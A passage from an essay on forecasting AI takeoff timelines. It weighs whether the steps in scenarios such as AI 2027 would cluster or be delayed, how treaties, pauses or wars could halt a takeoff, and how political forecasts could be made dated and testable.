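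Some forecasters now adjust their forecasts for problems they can't foresee. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, partly to account for such problems. He also assumed a 25 percent chance that some unknown bottleneck would make the next stage of the takeoff last at least six months. These adjustments are guesses, but forecasters who don't make them are assuming that their model includes every relevant factor.

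### The case for clustering

The best reason to expect the steps to happen together is that one shock could drive all of them, much as Gorbachev's decision not to use force drove the changes across eastern Europe in 1989. A takeoff could be such a shock, because the same AI that speeds up research could also draft treaties, run factories and alarm every government at once.

If so, the chances of the separate steps shouldn't be multiplied as though they were unrelated. Suppose each of three steps has a 30 percent chance of happening within a year. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 2.7 percent. But suppose a major shock has a one-in-four chance of happening, and each step has a 90 percent chance if the shock happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance of all three is about 18 percent.

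The political events of September 2026 give this argument some support. Coxon's resignation, the US-China agreement on an AI dialogue and the White House accord all came within three weeks. But the dialogue came out of trade talks and a state visit, so the three events had at least partly different causes. The two agreements were also easy steps, since neither required much of anyone.

So far, some steps in *AI 2027* are running late and others have come early. By August 2026, AI progress was only somewhat behind the scenario's schedule, but there was still no sign that China had merged its AI projects. The MIRI essay had doubted that it would, expecting Chinese leaders to be content to follow closely behind. In the United States, public alarm from an AI company insider came 13 months earlier than in the scenario. If a single cause were already setting the pace of every step, they would all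 be early or all be late. But superintelligence would be a greater shock than anything that happened in 2026, so these events can't show how closely the steps would follow one another after it.

### The case for delay

Some steps can't start until others have finished. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes an example from AI Futures Project's work on *AI 2040*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree a pause in the scenario before either had a superhuman coder. It then realised that much of the technology for checking a robust agreement didn't exist, so it added an earlier crash programme to develop it. If governments don't start such a programme early, the time it takes will be added in full to the time needed to agree the treaty.

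The delays can also be much larger than the speed-ups. The MIRI essay accepts that a breakthrough in chips could speed up a takeoff, but argues that firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down by more. A recession could also slow it, though by less, by cutting the money for new data centres. If a takeoff expected to last nine months goes three times as fast, it ends six months early, but if a war or a law makes it three times as slow, it ends 18 months late.

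Steps can also finish much earlier than expected. The speed-up of AI research in 2026 surprised even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project. Faster research also brings every later AI milestone closer, while a faster court ruling shortens only that one legal case. And governments sometimes skip a step, such as ratification. The asymmetry is therefore a good reason to expect the whole chain to take longer than its most likely version, but a weaker reason to expect AI research to run late.

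### When one step stops another

The simulation assumes that every step eventually happens, but in reality one step can prevent later ones. If governments frightened by the takeoff agree to a treaty that halts AI training, the takeoff ends and superintelligence doesn't arrive on schedule. *AI 2027* avoids this conflict by placing its treaties after superintelligence in both endings. So for everything to happen within months, the treaty has to come soon after superintelligence.

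War could also end a takeoff. In CFG's "Hot War" scenario, an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains, and the largest training runs grow more slowly than before. In "Diplomacy", a serious AI incident has the same effect. But in a scenario with many AI-driven cyberattacks, training speeds up for a time because developers rush to build AIs that can defend against them.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If every month brings a 5 percent chance that a treaty, a pause or a war halts the takeoff, the chance that it runs to the end without a halt is 0.95^*n* for a takeoff of *n* months:

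| Length of takeoff | Chance of no halt |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% |
| 12 months | 54% |
| 24 months | 29% |

The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the real chance would probably rise as governments grew more alarmed. A takeoff is most likely to finish if it is short or stays secret, and the faster governments notice and act, the more likely they are to stop it. Multiplying the separate chances of a fast takeoff and a fast government response may therefore overstate the chance that both happen.

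Forecasts can have the same effect. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave dates that assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same post they called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If enough powerful people believe the forecast and take the advice, superintelligence will come later than forecast, even if the forecasters judged the technology correctly.

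A halted takeoff could still bring political upheaval. In a single year, a government might seize its AI companies, come close to war and agree to an emergency pause, even without superintelligence. This version needs fewer steps than the full scenario and gives governments a reason to act before the technology is finished. But it would not include the robot economy, and humans would have to negotiate any treaty.

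### How to make the timing testable

*AI 2027* made more dated, numerical predictions than most technology forecasts do, so its authors could grade them. It predicted that AIs would score 85 percent on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. It also predicted that the leading AI company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

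Even so, a mistake in one forecast shows how precise a prediction has to be. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that coding time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. Whether the forecast was slightly too slow or much too fast therefore depends on which curve is used to judge it. Writers should publish the exact curve they want to be judged by.

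Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly asked for more precise definitions and for predictions for earlier milestones, which would let readers tell that a fast timeline was failing before its final date. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

The political half of a scenario needs the same treatment. For each step, writers could report the most likely date, the median and a range they expect to be right 80 percent of the time. They should also name the event they are counting from, because counting from the first talks instead of the last round can add years. These numbers can go in a note beside the story, where *AI 2027* already puts many of its technical forecasts. That would address the AI Futures Project's objection that it would be awkward to write "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the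 middle of a story.

Writers would also need to report how the steps depend on one another. A forecaster might say that if a leading company announces an automated coder, there is a 40 percent chance that the US government will control most of the country's AI computing power within six months. Anyone could check that forecast six months after such an announcement, though it would remain untested if no company made one. One such forecast would prove little, but twenty, covering several countries and both fast and slow steps, would begin to show whether a forecaster's political dates deserve as much trust as the technical ones.
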